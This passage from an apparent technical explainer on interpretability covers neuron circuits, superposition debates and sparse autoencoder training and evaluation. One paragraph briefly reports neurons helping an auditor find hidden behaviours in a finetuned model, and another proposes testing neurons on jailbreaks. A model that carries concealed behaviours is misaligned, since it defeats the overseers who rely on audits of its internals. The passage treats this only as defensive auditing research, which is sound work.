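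One neuron in layer 23, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Rescaling only this neuron, by factors between 0 and 2, made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the examples.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons take part in the two steps, but the diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the choice of the other 23 depended on how meaningful their descriptions looked. Choosing a separate multiplier for each group, anywhere from −4 to 4, also made it easier to find an effect. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe them.

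### The gate and the two signs

Many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, have gated neurons of a kind known as SwiGLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and x is the normalized stream. The first factor is the gate. A large positive gate lets the second factor through, with its sign unchanged, while a negative gate nearly blocks it. With readings of 3 or −3 for the gate and 2 or −2 for the other factor, the activations are:

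| Gate reading, g · x | Other reading, u · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

If w is the neuron's output vector, a strongly positive activation pushes the residual stream along w, and a strongly negative one pushes it the opposite way. The two directions can play different roles, so researchers now often describe a neuron's two signs, or poles, separately. Collecting only the highest activations misses the effects of the strongly negative ones.

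The weak activations in the last two rows can also matter. Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations from a language model, then used "double-negative" activations to restore its reasoning. Measuring only the loss on general text can miss damage to an ability like this.

### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9 percent, which is small but not negligible. For example, a loss of 2 nats would rise by 0.058 nats, and the geometric mean probability of the right token would fall by about 5.6 percent.

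The figure also leaves out the shared expert in each layer, which runs on every token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 expert neurons in each layer but, as inneratom-ai (2026) notes in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduces the share needed to 12 percent.

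inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models, looking for the smallest share of neurons that keeps the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models in all four dense families needed a smaller share, which fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons per token rose with size:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
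| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons, because predicting the next token in ordinary text draws on spelling, grammar, topic and much else, while the agreement benchmark tests only the choice between two verb forms. But they rule out a readable neuron-by-neuron account of everything a large model computes for one token.

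Expert neurons may look clean partly because of the router. Such a neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but the neuron only receives the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar vectors, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The same may not be true of the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

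### Modes and descriptions

A neuron that is active on apparently unrelated texts may still do the same thing in all of them. Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's activations by computation instead of by topic. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the output, then clustered activations with similar traces and called each cluster a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron, for example, was mainly about Colorado but had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

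Most of a neuron's effect on later parts of the model came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Research agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which Tigges and colleagues then tested in several ways:

- A judge model that had the description could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text, with 95 percent accuracy.
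- In a simulation, a model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone.
- From the description, it was possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent figure is the weakest of these results because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a description as vague as "places in the American West" would also separate its passages from most random ones. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. The simulation result is more informative because it measures whether the predictions can replace the neuron's actual activations in the model, though it covers only the strong ones.

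All of these tests also need a baseline of arbitrary directions. Researchers can treat the projection onto a random direction in the space of neuron activations as if it were a neuron, and put it through the same procedure. If it gets equally good descriptions, the method can describe almost anything and the scores aren't evidence about neurons in particular. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines for this reason. The output coordinates that Arora and colleagues tested serve a similar purpose, because each one mixes thousands of neurons. The hundredfold gap in circuit size is good evidence that the neuron axes are special.

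### What neurons add to the stream

Most of the descriptions so far concern what activates a neuron. For a circuit, what the neuron does when active is at least as important. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses these effects to answer three common objections to neurons.

One objection to using neurons as units is that they activate on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, although its automatically generated description doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding a negative multiple of its output weights, w. Across the cases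 they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

Another objection is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The remaining objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, is partly right. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret the large circuit they formed.

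The 1 percent figure depends on how well Shone and Dunlap can read an output vector. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the lens averages the slopes from the layer's stream to the model's later computation over many token positions, which gives a matrix that translates a vector into the words it tends to promote. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and that leaving out the worst ones improves the readings. A noisy reading could hide a second concept, and some outputs may not correspond to words at all.

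In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks. They chose neurons by their most activating passages, descriptions and J-lens readings, without training anything. The chosen neurons were generally better than keyword or similarity search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Comparing a finetuned model's neurons with the original model's also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A neuron can be useful in these ways even if its description is incomplete.

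### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

These results make neurons more attractive as interpretable units, but most of the results are compatible with some superposition. Cammarata goes further and argues, from four main premises, that the evidence for superposition was misread.

The original example, a circuit with the car feature in dog neurons, was wrong. It was the only circuit of its kind that Cammarata and Chris Olah published, and Cammarata knows of no second one with the right shape. The error removes an important piece of evidence, but the lack of a second example is harder to interpret because researchers turned to autoencoders soon afterwards and few were still looking for circuits among neurons.

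A shortage of neurons doesn't lead to arbitrary mixtures of features. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had neurons for many specific kinds of car. If networks combined unrelated features when they had too few neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret, but they were interpretable too. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, but it comes from image classifiers, while the case for superposition in language models rests largely on the enormous number of rare things they know. Results also differ between image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable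 explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

Neurons that appear to mix unrelated things have an ordinary explanation. Cammarata now interprets the neuron for cars and cats as detecting a V shape that the two share. In a language model, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" later also responded to "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas, so finding a plausible chain afterwards is weak evidence. Watching the neuron grow, as Cammarata did in some cases, gives much better evidence, but it requires saved copies of the model from throughout its training.

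Most neurons in modern language models have one main job. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He notes that the numbers depend on what counts as one job, for instance whether the same idiom in two languages counts once or twice, and warns against relying on any single score for how clean a network is. About 97 percent of the neurons he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

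Weak activations are a more serious problem for this premise than the choice of labels. Cammarata's neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and including such cases lowers the share of neurons with a single function. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that when a neuron responds to one feature at strong activations and several at weaker ones, this is a sign of superposition. Audits that focus on strong activations therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

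Researchers also can't dismiss weak activations just because each one is small. Suppose a layer has 3,776 of them, as many as Tigges and colleagues removed from the chosen experts, and each adds a vector 1 percent as long as a strong neuron's. Their sum is about 0.6 times as long as the strong neuron's vector if they point in random directions, and about 38 times as long if they all point the same way. Ablation is the only way to tell which case is closer to the truth, and the results above suggest that removing weak activations does only modest damage on ordinary text.

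Neuron descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a model should predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because unexpected and harmful behaviour is likely to appear there. The essay proposes testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

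Even if every neuron were clean, the parts of the model between neurons would still need an explanation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 112 neurons for each dimension of its stream. Linsefors adds that the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, when we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

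A complete list of neuron descriptions would also leave unexplained why the model attended to one word and not another, because attention heads have no privileged axes to describe. RelP makes this gap easy to overlook because it freezes attention weights, so a circuit can score well without explaining the attention pattern.

Other researchers reacted cautiously to Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

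Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This may be the most important open question for anyone choosing units, because describing single neurons well doesn't settle it. A feature can depend on a particular pattern across 50 neurons even if each neuron has a clear meaning of its own. In one distillation experiment, a single neuron of a dense model corresponded to a mixture of about 150 neurons in a sparser one. Where combinations like these carry the information, the neuron axes don't give researchers a way to find the relevant directions, so they need another method.

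## Training a sparse autoencoder on activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns such directions from the model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one latent, and its weight in the sum is that latent's activation. Bricken and colleagues and a second group brought the method to language models in 2023. The next year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, worked out how to train very large ones. The original version is

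z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is an activation vector with d entries, and z holds the activations of n latents, where n is usually many times d. The encoder matrix E has one row per latent, which determines what the latent responds to. The decoder matrix D has one column per latent, which is the direction the latent contributes. The vectors b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts all four to minimize

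L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. Neither term measures whether the latents are meaningful. The method relies on the hope that if few features are present in any one input, the shortest list of directions that accurately reconstructs the activation will consist of those features.

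### One pass by hand

We can use the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example as a tiny dictionary, making them both the rows of E and the columns of D and setting b and c to zero.

| Features active | x | z | x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

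The autoencoder reconstructs a single active feature exactly. When two features are active, each of their latents has half the correct value, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. When all three are active and cancel out, the reconstruction error is zero even though the autoencoder has detected none of them, so we can't conclude from a low reconstruction error that it has found the features.

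The error in the middle row comes from the encoder, since the same decoder would return x exactly if z were (1, 1, 0). The encoder computes each latent in one step, without correcting for the other active latents. Different encoder weights wouldn't help, because latent 1 would have to equal 1 on feature 1 alone, on features 1 and 2, and on features 1 and 3. Those three points don't lie on a line, so a linear function plus a constant that equals 1 at all three equals 1 everywhere, and latent 1 would be active on every input.

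A second step would solve the problem by keeping the two latents that the encoder picked and finding the values that best reconstruct x, which are 1 and 1. Gao and colleagues did this with trained autoencoders, freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents and optimizing only their values. This noticeably reduced both the reconstruction error and the language model's loss when the model ran on the reconstruction. Some of an autoencoder's error therefore comes from the encoder's quick estimates of these values rather than from features missing from the dictionary.

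### Which latents stay active

The L1 penalty makes activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose x lies along one latent's direction and has length 1. The loss for an activation of z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1, and a latent whose correct activation is below 0.1 is set to zero. Most later variants try to avoid shrinkage by choosing the active latents in some other way.

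TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. At equal sparsity, it reconstructed activations better than ReLU with L1. Its drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a rare chemical name.

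BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary by token. It keeps the k × B largest latent activations across a batch of B tokens, so each token has k active latents on average. A token's active latents then depend on the other tokens in the batch, so after training, a fixed threshold estimated from the data replaces the batch-wide selection.

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 0.3, a value of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0. The loss penalizes the number of active latents (L0) instead of the size of their activations. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves L0 unchanged, so the slope of L0 is zero almost everywhere and training has to use a smoothed estimate. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) replaced the plain L0 penalty with one that grows with the squared distance between L0 and a target number.

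Matryoshka training addresses a different fault. As a dictionary gets wider, general latents tend to split into narrow ones or lose some of their cases to them. Matryoshka training adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first m latents for a different m:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂₁…ₘ‖²

The first latents have to reconstruct x as well as possible without the rest, which encourages them to represent common, general features. Some papers, including *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025), use the name Matryoshka for a related loss that varies k instead. Matryoshka training can be combined with any of the other variants.

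The large public dictionaries now mostly use TopK or JumpReLU. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses TopK, while Gemma Scope 2 combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. BatchTopK is common in research comparisons, where the baseline is usually ReLU with an L1 penalty.

### Choosing a site and collecting activations

McDougall and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream after the MLP. The stream contains everything available to later layers, so it is the natural choice for studying what a model represents at a given depth. The two outputs show what a single layer adds. Replacing the stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than replacing either output did.

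For a single dictionary, Gao and colleagues chose a layer about three quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer with many features that wasn't yet specialized for predicting the next token. Tracing a circuit, by contrast, requires a dictionary at every layer the circuit passes through.

The next step is to run the model on a large amount of text and collect the vector at each token. If each vector has 5,120 numbers stored at two bytes each, a billion tokens take up about 10 terabytes per layer. The text should resemble the text the dictionary will be used on. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues further trained dictionaries built from ordinary text on the chat models' own replies. They also rescaled the vectors to a standard average size so that the same training settings worked across layers.

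A few extreme vectors can spoil the training. Many models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they put about 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on this model that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

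Leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. The Qwen Team dropped all vectors of extreme length. Delisle and Tan instead subtracted each vector's component along the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested.

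When a model has massive activations, the L1 penalty also makes the most important latents more consistent across training runs. TopK can build the dominant direction from one latent or from several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel, at the same loss, so each run finds a different set. In GPT-2, only 5.5 percent of the 50 TopK latents with the largest ablation effects had a close match in another run. The figure was 11.5 percent for JumpReLU, 17.5 percent for BatchTopK and 100 percent for ReLU with L1, which favours a single latent because several partly aligned ones need larger activations in total. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1 percent. Anyone who ranks TopK latents by importance should therefore add such a penalty or remove the dominant direction first.

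### Width and sparsity

Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better and contain more specific latents, but they take more compute to train. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tokens and about twice as much compute per token, so total compute roughly triples. Larger language models also need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

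Low reconstruction error isn't enough to justify a choice of dictionary width or of k, the number of latents active per token. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could assign one latent to every possible vector and reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, without revealing any structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, where that dimension is 768, latents trained with k = 512 were active on a large share of tokens and had less interpretable effects.

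Even moderate increases in k can make latents less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 dictionaries with three widths and three values of k, then checked whether latents that were active on a sentence were still active on a paraphrase. Rare latents stayed active 64.5 percent of the time with k = 32 and 49.7 percent with k = 128, even though the reconstruction error fell. Width made little difference. With a larger k, more of the active latents are nearly tied with latents just below the cutoff, so a small change in wording can swap them. Some of the drop may be legitimate, since a rare latent can represent a particular word that the paraphrase leaves out. Qwen-Scope offers most of its dictionaries with both k = 50 and k = 100, so users can check whether a finding depends on k.

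### Training and dead latents

Training is fairly standard. McDougall and colleagues used Adam with batches of 4,096 vectors and a learning rate of 0.00007, and raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps. They initialized the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and kept every decoder column at length 1. Without a fixed length, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could halve its activations and double the length of its decoder columns, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

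The main problem is that latents die, meaning they stop activating on any input. A latent that is never in the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died.

Tang and colleagues give a small example of how training can get stuck in this state. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one latent responds to both and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while a second latent is dead. The errors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their effects on the first latent cancel, so the gradient is zero. Training stops with one polysemantic latent and one dead one, even though using a separate latent for each feature would bring the error to zero.

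In 2023, researchers restarted dead latents with new weights. Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the highest pre-activations to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and with both changes only 7 percent of the latents in a dictionary of 16 million were dead. The Qwen Team gave the auxiliary loss a weight of 1/32 and had almost no dead latents. Latents that are active too often are also a problem because they are harder to describe. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for them, which left no latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

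### Labelling and testing the result

Researchers describe the finished latents with the same automated methods they use for neurons. They also need to test the dictionary's replacement fidelity, and the choice of baseline strongly affects how good the result looks. Replacing GPT-4's stream with the reconstruction from Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary avoided 98.2 percent of the added loss that setting the stream to zero would cause. But zeroing the stream destroys the model, so even poor reconstructions score well on this measure. GPT-4 with the reconstruction performed only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

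A short extra round of training can reduce the damage that the reconstruction does to the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues finetuned some dictionaries with a loss that also included the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. This favours latents that matter for the predictions over ones that only account for a lot of variance, but it doesn't guarantee that the latents are the units the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) found that an SAE recovered the known units of a small transformer less accurately than a transcoder did.

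### Latents and errors as nodes of a circuit

To use latents in a circuit, researchers have to account for the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as

x = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + ε

where dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i, and ε is whatever remains after the reconstruction. Since ε makes the equation exact, the model's output doesn't change. Every latent at every token position becomes a node of the circuit, and so does every ε. Marks and colleagues scored the nodes by attribution with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold, and then did the same for the connections.

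They tried this on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents at each site. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But they counted output coordinates as neurons, the choice that Arora and colleagues later showed biases the comparison against neurons.

The error nodes are a more lasting difficulty. They accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing them from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. An error node counts as one node, but in this model it is a vector of 512 numbers with no description. A circuit that depends on its error nodes is therefore only partly explained, however few nodes it has.

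An error node can also contain part of a feature that the dictionary has a latent for. In the two-feature example above, ε is (0.25, 0.43), which is as large as the reconstruction. Ablating latent 1 while keeping ε subtracts only half of feature 1 from the stream, so the ablation understates how much the feature matters. The circuit diagram gives no sign of this.

Circuits small enough to read by hand were also far from complete. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuit still showed a plausible mechanism, in which some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the relative clause, and a final group promoted the matching verb form.

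Latents can be useful even without a complete circuit. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then inspected the latents the classifier relied on, and the researchers ablated those that seemed related to gender. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. Accuracy at predicting gender from the classifier's output fell from 87.4 to 54 percent, close to chance.

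### What lies between two latents

A dictionary shortens the list of nodes, but it doesn't simplify the computation that connects them. Suppose latent i is in the residual stream before an MLP layer, and latent j is in the stream after it. Leaving out attention and normalization, the effect of a small change in i on the reading of j is

eⱼ·dᵢ + Σₘ sₘ (rₘ·dᵢ)(eⱼ·wₘ)

Here eⱼ is the encoder row of latent j. For neuron m, rₘ is the input row, wₘ is the output column, and sₘ is the slope of the nonlinearity at the neuron's current input. The first term is the direct path through the stream. The sum runs over every neuron in the layer, 3,072 in GPT-2 Small, so one line in a circuit diagram can stand for thousands of small effects. The slopes also change with the input, so a connection measured on one prompt may be weaker, absent or reversed on another. A transcoder avoids the sum by replacing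 the MLP layer.

TopK adds another difficulty, because slopes don't show which latents will cross the cutoff. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest readings are 1, 0.52 and 0.5. If a change upstream lowers the second reading by 0.03, that latent's activation drops from 0.52 to 0 and the third latent's rises from 0 to 0.5. An estimate based on the slopes would give only a drop of 0.03 in the second latent's activation and no change in the third's.

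*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examined five pairs of public TopK dictionaries in neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Ablating one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the active set accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the squared change in activations. In a pair that used ReLU instead, their share was 5 percent.

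Li corrects for this by adding the predicted changes to all the readings and then picking the top k again. On one pair of dictionaries, this reduced the median relative error of the predictions from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model, the corrected ones predicted its choice of verb form less accurately than the uncorrected ones. The swaps in the top k changed the stream more than the model's own computation had. These swaps seem to be partly a product of the dictionary, so a researcher who wants to know how an ablation affects the model's output should rerun the model.

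### Public dictionaries and their cost

Someone who studies a popular open model may not need to train anything. The largest current collections cover every layer:

| Release | Models | Sites | Latents per dictionary | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Three per layer | 16,000 or 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers | 10 to 150 |
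| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for both the base and chat models, but those with a million latents cover only the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, but OpenAI released only a tool for viewing its latents.

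Covering a whole model takes a large number of weights. A Qwen-Scope dictionary for the 27-billion-parameter model has about 82,000 latents, each with 5,120 encoder weights and 5,120 decoder weights, or roughly 840 million weights in total. The dictionaries for all 64 layers have about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself, and Qwen-Scope includes a second set for the other value of k.

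*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a smaller, independent release for a newer Qwen model, also covers 64 layers, but each dictionary has 40,960 latents and was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. The public Pythia-70M dictionaries that Li studied were trained on 8.2 billion tokens, for a model several hundred times smaller. A dictionary trained only on code may poorly represent how the model handles other text.

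In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their team has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs. They are more interested in using dictionaries to debug strange model behaviour than in designing new variants.

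## Checking whether autoencoder features are the right units

Researchers have no list of true features to compare against, so they test predictions that should hold if an autoencoder has found them. The same latents should reappear in wider dictionaries and repeated training runs, trained dictionaries should clearly beat random ones, and latents should be at least as useful as simpler tools. Autoencoders have done badly on most of these tests, although some are weaker than they look.

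### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries often divide a general latent into narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits and one to strings that encode readable text. All three are sensible units, but the number of boxes in a circuit diagram depends on the dictionary's width as well as on the model.

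Absorption is harder to spot. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. One latent seemed to respond to words starting with S but was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the starts-with-S direction. The general latent's strongest activations would not reveal this exception.

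A small example shows why training favours this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" by perpendicular unit vectors g and s, and stores "sun" as g and "short" as g + s.

| Word | Stored vector | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | g | "starts with S" at 1 | "starts with S" at 1 |
| "short" | g + s | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 |

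With absorption, the "short" latent has the direction (g + s)/√2. The general latent computes g·x − s·x, which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but on "short" the absorbing dictionary has one active latent instead of two and a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2, so its L0 and L1 penalty are both lower. Absorption can happen whenever one feature implies another.

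Tang and colleagues show that absorption can also arise when the loss contains only the reconstruction error. In their example, one latent responds to border collies and another to all other dogs. They prove that training can stall at solutions like this, where no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone would reduce the loss. The proof assumes that features are so rare that two seldom occur together.

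Absorption can cause false negatives in circuit analysis. Someone who ablates the "starts with S" latent will see no effect on "short", and may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the first letter of that word. More training data doesn't reliably help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. Matryoshka training tries to fix the problem, and Bushnaq and colleagues claim that their weight components do not split at all.

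### Different runs, different latents

If latents are the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same model and data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only about 30 percent of them. ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK autoencoders.

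Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) offer a milder interpretation in *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*. They found that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. For example, one run might cover a plane with latents pointing north and east, and another might cover the same plane with latents pointing north-east and north-west. Only the plane is then a property of the model, so a circuit diagram that names the individual latents is partly arbitrary. However, Delisle and Tan's results for TopK in GPT-2 showed that unstable latents can be important.

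Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired each latent with one in the reference, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. A latent has a counterpart if both pairings pick the same reference latent. It is a strict match if the cosine similarity is also at least 0.7 both times. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

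| Dictionary | Training tokens | Latents with a counterpart | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Having a counterpart is weak evidence by itself, because the two latents can have unrelated descriptions. In one pair with medium similarity, the first latent's description was about medical topics and the second's was about mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index number, which is very unlikely unless the two runs had the same starting weights. If they did, that could account for some of the agreement.

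Strict matches were still increasing at 50 million tokens, and comparing two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens each would show how much more they can increase. But reconstruction was often close to the reference with a small fraction of the data, so good reconstruction is not evidence that another run would find the same latents.

The choice of tokens also matters. Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as different from each other as possible, which favoured unusually long vectors. The resulting latents had better description scores than those from random selection in 79 percent of comparisons, but the reconstructions were worse.

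### Is there one correct set?

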